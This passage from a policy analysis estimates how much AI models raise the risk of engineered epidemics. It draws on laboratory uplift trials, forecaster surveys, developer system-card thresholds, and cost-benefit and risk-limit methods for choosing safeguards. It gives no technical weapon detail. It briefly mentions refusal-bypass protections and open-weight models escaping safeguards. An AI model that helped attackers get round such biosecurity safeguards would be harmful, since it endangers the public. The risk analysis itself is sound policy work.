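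AI consistently improves performance more on computer-based tasks than in laboratory work. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites a study in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without it across eight sets of biology tasks. On one hard test of virology troubleshooting, the Hindustan Times reports, novices with AI scored 28% and leading experts 22%, while recent models working alone scored 55% to 61%, about twice what the novices scored with AI. The measured gain could therefore rise even if the model stays the same, as people get better at using it or interfaces improve.

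AI developers mostly test written plans. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues at Amazon asked people with a little relevant coursework to plan hypothetical attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. One group used only a search engine, another used a model from the start, and a third planned without the model and then revised with it. Specialists graded the plans without knowing which group had written them. Some plans written with the model received expert-level ratings for their instructions, but the study confirmed a material gain only for radiological weapons.

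The design is careful, and the biology result is reassuring about the model tested. But that result has limited bearing on pandemics, because the scenarios only had to aim at 100 or more casualties, and most attacks of that size would stay local.

In November 2026 the developer Reflection published a much weaker test in its *Beam Model Technical Report*. Novices had five hours to write a laboratory plan with help from either Reflection's new model, Beam, or Kimi K3, an existing model from another company. Reflection concluded that neither model materially helps novices, but acknowledged that the sample was small and had a large outlier. The test had no internet-only group, so it can show at most whether Beam helps more than Kimi K3. The conclusion that neither model materially helps would have to rest on both sets of plans being poor. Reflection has started laboratory trials for its more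 capable models.

| Study | Participants | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | Three core laboratory tasks | 5.2% with AI, 6.6% without |
| Romero-Severson and colleagues | 10 novices | Routine laboratory task, first attempt | 3 of 5 with AI, 1 of 5 without |
| AI Security Institute | Non-experts | Writing a workable protocol | Almost 5 times as likely with AI |
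| Study cited in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* | Novices | Eight sets of computer tasks | 4.16 times as accurate with AI |
| Gupta and colleagues | People with some coursework | Written attack plans | No confirmed material gain in biology |
| Reflection | Novices | Written laboratory plan | No material help found, no internet-only group |

### What forecasters expect

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, has asked about the whole chain at once. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises a 2025 survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. The question was how likely it is that people will cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, and how the answer would change if AI reached certain abilities. The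 experts' median answers were:

| Condition | Chance in 2028 |
|---|---|
| No condition | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI lets half of non-experts make a live virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% |

The last row combines two kinds of safeguards. AI companies keep their models' weights private and protect the models against tricks that get around refusals, and the law requires firms that sell synthetic genetic material to screen customers and orders. Based on the median answers, the two together remove about nine-tenths of the added risk.

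Most participants thought AI would not match the virologists until after 2030, but the institute and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. Taken literally, the survey would imply a present risk of 1.5%, five times the baseline.

*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) later asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists about Active Site's trial before its results were known. Its question on epidemics was slightly broader than the earlier one, since it also counted outbreaks with $1 trillion in damage. The median was still 0.3%, although AI had by then passed the test that was expected to raise it. The panels differed, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that people give a test score more weight when they imagine it than after an AI achieves it.

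The forecasts behind the median varied widely. A quarter of the 77 forecasters put the chance at 0.005% or less and a quarter put it at 1% or more, a 200-fold difference. When 65 of them answered again after seeing the trial's results and each other's forecasts, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The median fell to 0.2%, and the range became much narrower. Some of the narrowing may have come from seeing each other's forecasts rather than the trial's results.

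Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters what a repeat of the trial with 2026 models would imply. If 25% of the AI group and 5% of the internet group completed the core tasks, the median estimate of the chance of an epidemic would roughly double to 0.7%. If half of participants succeeded, it would be 1.3%. The forecasters expected lower completion rates, with a median prediction for the AI group of 7% in 2026 and 11% in 2030.

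These predictions deserve caution because forecasters have both underestimated and overestimated AI. They expected it to take years longer than it did to match virologists on a written test, and to help novices in the laboratory far more than it did. Virologists, who know the work best, made the least accurate forecasts of the trial, with a median of 40% for the AI group.

The survey's 0.3% is not directly comparable with Righetti's baseline of 0.15%. His figure covers deliberate attacks by up to five people and counts epidemics that kill at least 10,000. The survey includes laboratory accidents and attacks by states, but counts only events that kill at least 100,000. AI help for novices would leave some of the risk from accidents and states unchanged, which is one reason a fivefold gain in the laboratory might only double the total risk.

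### What developers declare about their models

Anthropic and OpenAI both distinguish between helping people make known kinds of biological weapon and helping them make new ones. In its 2026 system cards, the safety reports it publishes with its models, Anthropic treats the threshold for known weapons as reached and the threshold for novel ones as not reached. In the June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, it wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed the novel-weapons threshold.

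OpenAI's equivalent of the lower threshold is its "High" level for biology, which covers meaningful help to novices in creating known threats. OpenAI has applied that level as a precaution since July 2025. In December 2025 it described GPT-5.2 as "on the cusp" of helping novices cause severe biological harm, according to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*.

An analyst can use these declarations as evidence that p may have risen, but they are not measured probabilities and don't show the size of any increase. Companies apply the lower threshold partly because they can no longer rule out that a model meets it, and Anthropic said of an earlier 2026 model, Claude Opus 4.6, that it was "not sure how uplift measured on an evaluation translates into real world uplift".

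Crossing the lower threshold would mainly make attempts and successes more common, because more people could make existing pathogens. Past epidemics would remain a reasonable guide to how many people would die. Crossing the second threshold could introduce a new pathogen to a population with no immunity, and doctors might have no vaccine or treatment ready. The pathogen could be more likely to take off and could kill more people when it did, so both p and E would rise. This is the change in Righetti's scenario with deadlier epidemics.

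The second threshold concerns trained biologists, whom the laboratory trials left out, so the evidence on them comes from written tasks. In a trial reported in Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, biologists with PhDs scored 0.64 out of 1 on a planning exercise with the model and 0.37 with the internet alone, though no plan was fully workable. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* describes AI agents that run design software themselves, which would let an expert try far more designs than before. The expert would still not know which designs would spread among people, and Montague considers finding that out the hardest step.

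### The range of gains

The next table uses Righetti's central values to estimate what the laboratory results would mean for the yearly chance of an epidemic. It multiplies the laboratory success rate of everyone without a PhD in laboratory biology by each gain and keeps his other numbers unchanged, except in the last row.

| Gain for people without a biology PhD | Where the gain comes from | Yearly chance | Compared with baseline |
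|---|---|---|---|
| None | Baseline | 0.16% | — |
| 1.42-fold | Hong and colleagues, typical task | 0.18% | 1.1 times |
| 2.62-fold | Upper end of their interval | 0.23% | 1.4 times |
| 5-fold | Hypothetical trial put to forecasters | 0.33% | 2 times |
| About 10-fold, with more attempts and abler biologists | Righetti's main AI scenario | 1.14% | 7 times |

The fivefold row agrees with the rough doubling that forecasters estimated by judgement. Some of the agreement is luck, since the two estimates cover different events.

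For mid-2025 models, the evidence is therefore consistent with anything from no increase to an increase of about 40%, if AI helped only novices. The evidence does not rule out a doubling or more from the models of late 2026, because nobody has tested them on novices in a laboratory. Righetti's sevenfold rise is possible, but it would require more people willing to attempt an attack and laboratory gains several times larger than any trial with published counts supports.

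The gain for biologists is untested, but it could matter more than everything the trials measured. On Righetti's numbers, doubling biologists' laboratory success would add 0.12 percentage points to the yearly chance, nearly twice what a 2.62-fold gain for everyone else would add. A trial with trained biologists is feasible, though METR's author expects it to be much harder to design and recruit for.

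The change in E is the weakest input. Righetti's fourfold increase in the central toll is a judgement, and the forecasting surveys asked only whether an epidemic would exceed a fixed size, not by how much. No ethical trial could measure how many people a new disease would kill. The effect of AI on the number of attempts is nearly as uncertain, because laboratory trials recruit paid volunteers and do not measure how many people would want to carry out an attack.

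## Using the estimate to set thresholds and choose safeguards

An estimate with a very wide range can still be enough to make a decision if every value in the range leads to the same choice. Righetti's main AI scenario has a median of 14,000 expected deaths a year and a 90% range from 1,200 to 305,000. A company that would add a safeguard at 1,000 deaths a year can act without narrowing that range, but if its threshold were 20,000, it would have to decide which part of the range to believe.

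### Harm thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities, concerns risks of "severe harm". Its April 2025 definition of this is death or grave injury for thousands of people, or economic damage of hundreds of billions of dollars. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that OpenAI was preparing a new version, but in September OpenAI still applied the existing one to its Astra model (*Path to Astra*).

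The definition of severe harm describes an outcome without specifying a probability. Every epidemic in Righetti's model kills at least 10,000 people, so each one would be severe harm whether its yearly chance is 0.15% or 1.05%. Righetti instead applies the definition to expected deaths per year. His estimate of 12,000 extra expected deaths a year is well above the "thousands" threshold. For the dollar threshold, he multiplies those deaths by $8.75 million, the value of a statistical life that the US Federal Emergency Management Agency uses, and gets about $100 billion a year.

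Economists estimate such values from what people pay for small reductions in their risk of dying. If 10,000 people would each pay $875 to remove a one-in-10,000 risk, together they would pay $8.75 million to prevent one expected death. This measures willingness to pay, not lost output or property, so it doesn't fit "economic damage" well. The $100 billion also falls short of "hundreds of billions", but it is based on Righetti's 12,000 deaths, which is a difference between medians. The means implied by his ranges differ by about 50,000 deaths, or $440 billion, which meets the threshold.

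The dollar value chosen per life matters less than the choice between median and mean. The US Department of Transportation's values for 2021 ranged from $7 million to $16.5 million per life, which would value 12,000 deaths at $84 billion to $198 billion. Whose deaths an agency counts matters far more than the dollar value. Americans are about 4% of the world's population, so if deaths fell evenly across countries, a US agency that counted only Americans would value the same gain at about $4 billion a year.

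OpenAI also sets a much lower threshold in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet Californian and European rules. The framework covers risks that a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in losses, in a single incident. When it published the document in May, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation for managing the most serious risks. An attack with a disease that doesn't spread could kill more than 50 people, but such attacks add little to expected harm. Righetti calculates that it would take more than ten a year, each killing over 100 people, to cause 1,000 expected deaths a year.

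OpenAI sorts models into tiers by what they can help people do, and does not estimate deaths for each model. Its rules for accepting the remaining risk consider the scale and probability of harm and add safety margins, but include no numerical limit. An estimate like Righetti's is therefore most useful for deciding how strong the safeguards at each tier should be.

Governments often use a grid instead. The UK's National Risk Register plots each risk's likelihood against its impact. Righetti placed his estimates on an adapted version and concluded that the capability gain would move epidemics caused by lone attackers into a more concerning category. A grid can show a sevenfold rise in probability, but it represents the tail poorly because its top impact band has to be open-ended. In Righetti's scenario with deadlier epidemics, expected deaths are almost four times those in his main scenario,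 but the yearly chance rises only from 1.05% to 1.3%. If both kinds of epidemic fall in the top band, the risk hardly moves on the grid. The register also measures impact on the UK, so Righetti's worldwide death tolls would have to be converted before they were plotted. An epidemic that killed 2.5 million people worldwide would kill about 20,000 in the UK if deaths were proportional to population.

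### Comparison with natural epidemics

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has guessed that releasing open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, would kill about 100,000 people a year in expectation if the models significantly helped amateurs make biological weapons. He was comparing this with a world in which nobody released such models and companies kept strong safeguards on their closed models.

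Vasco Grilo replied with a baseline estimate that epidemics killed an average of 0.0287% of the world's population each year from 1900 to 2023. For the 2025 population of 8.23 billion, that is about 2.4 million expected deaths a year, so Greenblatt's guess would raise the total by about 4%. Grilo said he had little idea whether the guess was too low or too high. Greenblatt said he knew of more formal models based on expert surveys, but they were not yet public.

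The ratio helps check whether the guess is plausible. At 2.5 million deaths per epidemic, 100,000 expected deaths a year means one extra epidemic about every 25 years, or a 4% chance a year. That is roughly four times the chance in Righetti's main scenario. But that scenario covers only groups of up to five people and assumes attackers get less help than some open models might eventually give. If Greenblatt is right, natural epidemics would still be the larger threat.

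But a 4% increase is not necessarily acceptable. Nobody chose the natural death rate as a tolerable level of risk, and 100,000 deaths a year are worth preventing if the cost is reasonable. The baseline also depends heavily on the 1918 influenza, which caused 85% of the deaths since 1899, excluding HIV/AIDS, in the historical list discussed earlier. If its share in Grilo's data is similar, removing it from the baseline would raise the 4% to nearly 30%.

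The size of the baseline matters more for judging the side effects of safeguards. If a restriction slowed vaccine research enough to raise natural epidemic deaths by half a percent from a baseline of 2.4 million, it would cause 12,000 deaths. That equals Righetti's estimate of the extra deaths from AI, so the restriction would save no lives overall even if it prevented all of those. Righetti recommends targeted measures, such as classifiers that block dangerous requests and the removal of dangerous material from training data. He compares them to requiring seat belts instead of banning cars.

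### Which safeguards pay

A safeguard can reduce the number of attempts, the crossing probability or the deaths in an epidemic. In the earlier case where AI doubles both attempts and the crossing probability, there are 20 attempts a year and 2 in 10,000 become epidemics. A local attack kills 5 people and an epidemic kills 2.5 million. The table shows how many expected deaths a 20% cut in each quantity would prevent.

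| What the safeguard cuts by 20% | Expected deaths a year | Deaths prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10,100 | — |
| Attempts, from 20 to 16 | 8,080 | 2,020 |
| Crossing probability, from 2 to 1.6 in 10,000 | 8,100 | 2,000 |
| Deaths per epidemic, from 2.5 million to 2 million | 8,100 | 2,000 |
| Deaths per local attack, from 5 to 4 | 10,080 | 20 |
| Attempts, crossing probability and deaths per epidemic | 5,200 | 4,900 |

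The three main cuts save almost the same number of lives because expected epidemic deaths are the product of the three quantities they reduce. Cutting attempts saves slightly more because it also prevents local attacks. Together the three cuts save 4,900 lives, less than the 6,020 total of their separate savings, because each cut reduces only the deaths that remain after the others.

At $8.75 million per life, each 20% cut is worth about $17.5 billion a year. A measure with a 50% chance of achieving that cut, and otherwise no effect, is worth half as much. The choice between the three measures therefore depends on what each costs and how confident we can be that it works.

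Police work and deterrence can reduce attempted attacks, but nobody knows how many attempts there are, so it is hard to tell whether a measure has worked. AI safeguards may also reduce attempts, because people who expect to fail are less likely to start.

AI companies can directly lower the crossing probability. Forecasters surveyed in 2025 predicted that protecting models and screening orders for synthetic genetic material would together remove about nine-tenths of the added risk. Safeguards on AI can prevent only the deaths that AI adds, which here are 7,550 of the 10,100. They also protect much less once an equally capable open-weight model is available. Safeguards can add substantial computing overhead. Constantin reports that the new monitoring OpenAI introduced after cybersecurity incidents adds about 20%.

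Early detection and vaccines reduce the deaths in an epidemic, whoever caused it and however they did it. Glennerster, Snyder and Tan's plan for vaccine capacity would cost $60 billion up front and $5 billion a year. If it cut deaths by 20%, it would prevent 500 of the 2,500 epidemic deaths from attacks each year in the worked case before the AI gain. Those 500 deaths are worth about $4.4 billion, less than the running costs alone. After the gain it would prevent 2,000 a year, worth $17.5 billion. The same cut applied to Grilo's natural baseline would save about 470,000 lives a year, so the case for vaccine capacity hardly depends on the risk of attack.

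A safeguard against epidemics also has to work in the largest ones. Under the log-normal curve that matches Righetti's range of death tolls, epidemics above a million deaths account for 92% of expected deaths. Halving the toll of every smaller epidemic would reduce expected deaths by only 4%, compared with 46% for halving the toll of the larger ones. A vaccine plan that works against familiar diseases but fails against a new one could miss much of the benefit.

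We can use the same dollar value to calculate how much harm AI must add to justify a safeguard of a given cost. The next table compares this break-even point with five estimates of the harm AI adds, assuming the safeguard removes half of it. The estimates are 2,000 deaths a year from Righetti's expert reviewers, 6,000 from all his reviewers, 12,000 from Righetti himself, 50,000 implied by his means, and 100,000 from Greenblatt.

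| Yearly cost of the safeguard | Added deaths a year at which it breaks even | Estimates above that level |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 230 | All five |
| $10 billion | 2,300 | All except the expert reviewers' |
| $100 billion | 23,000 | The implied mean and Greenblatt's |

Cheap safeguards are easily worth their cost if AI reaches the abilities in these scenarios, but the case for them is less certain with the models that researchers have tested in the laboratory. The 1.42-fold gain estimated for novices with mid-2025 models would apply only to people without a biology PhD, who account for about a quarter of the risk in Righetti's baseline. It would therefore raise his median of 2,000 deaths a year by about a tenth, or 200 deaths, which is close to the break-even point for a $1 billion safeguard. Companies therefore have to base their decisions partly on what they expect the next models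 to do.

### Acting on small and uncertain probabilities

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies far more spending on preventing catastrophes, even if it gives no weight to future generations. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. They combine the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for the next 100 years (10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for nuclear war) into a risk of at least 17% a century, or about 1.85% a decade.

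In their original calculation, they proposed a package of measures costing less than $400 billion over ten years and assumed it would cut the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. That would save about 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million each, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion, or $646 billion after discounting at 7% a year for ten years. The benefit exceeds the cost even though they used a low value for each life and a high discount rate, and left out benefits to other countries.

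They answer doubts about the inputs by saying that the estimates "need not be perfectly accurate", since the risk often only has to exceed some low value. In this example, the package breaks even if it cuts the risk by 0.062 percentage points, a thirtieth of the 1.85%. It should easily do so when all three dangers are counted, but it may not when only biological attacks are. Millett and Snyder-Beattie's power-law model of biological terrorism puts the chance of an attack that kills more than five billion people at 0.014% a decade. Removing this risk completely would justify spending only about $90 billion. Ord's estimate of 3% a century for engineered pandemics is about 20 times higher per decade, though it also covers accidents and attacks by states.

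The main objection is that this method gives guesses too much weight. When a catastrophe would kill billions, a small change in its estimated probability can outweigh everything else in the calculation, and no record exists to correct a wrong estimate. David Thorstad's criticism of Millett and Snyder-Beattie's extinction estimates applies here too. It is strongest for events that kill billions, where published probabilities differ by orders of magnitude. It is weaker for epidemics that kill a few million, because their estimated probabilities, though uncertain, are not especially small. A yearly chance of 1.05% adds up to 41% over 50 years, and even the baseline 0.15% adds up to 7%. Governments routinely plan for risks of that size.

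Carpenter and colleagues doubt that analysts can even list everything that might go wrong with advanced AI. They want one team to write detailed scenarios and a separate group of insurance underwriters to estimate the probability and cost of each, with both groups repeating the work over time. They expect this to temper both excessive pessimism and complacency. As a precedent, they cite a US government programme that asks insurers to estimate their losses from a hypothetical bombing in Atlanta. But that exercise assumes the attack happens, and insurers know which buildings they insure. Nobody has comparable information about how likely a pandemic-scale attack is, so the method would probably improve estimates of damage more than estimates of probability.

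A risk limit avoids some of these problems. A regulator sets a maximum yearly chance for an event of a given size, as safety rules for dams and nuclear plants often do, instead of adding up all possible deaths. Suppose the limit is 0.1% a year for an attack that kills at least a million people. About half the epidemics in Righetti's range are that large, so his baseline gives a yearly chance of 0.075%, which is within the limit. His main AI scenario gives about 0.5%, or about five times the limit.

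The regulator can apply this rule without assuming a maximum death toll or calculating an average, and the rule uses the part of the curve where the fits agree best. The three published curves for natural epidemics give estimates of 18% to 22% for the chance of reaching a million deaths, but their estimates for a billion deaths differ sevenfold. The regulator still has to estimate how often attacks become epidemics, which is the most disputed number. The rule also does not account for the cost of meeting the limit, and it treats an epidemic with a million deaths like one with 100 million unless the regulator sets further limits for larger events.

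Worst-case rules are meant to work without probabilities. The simplest one chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad. That doesn't help here, because a pandemic could kill billions whether or not a company adds a safeguard. A more useful rule chooses the option with the smallest maximum regret, where regret is how much worse a choice turns out than the best choice in hindsight. Suppose the $10 billion safeguard halves the added harm, and AI adds between 100 and 100,000 deaths a year. Buying the safeguard loses about $9.6 billion if the true number is 100, while not buying it loses about $430 billion if the true number is 100,000, so the rule favours buying.

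But the answer depends on the top of the range. A sceptic who thinks AI could add at most 4,000 deaths a year would expect to lose at most $7.5 billion by not buying the safeguard. That is less than the $9.6 billion lost by buying it if it proves unnecessary, so under the same rule the sceptic would not buy it.
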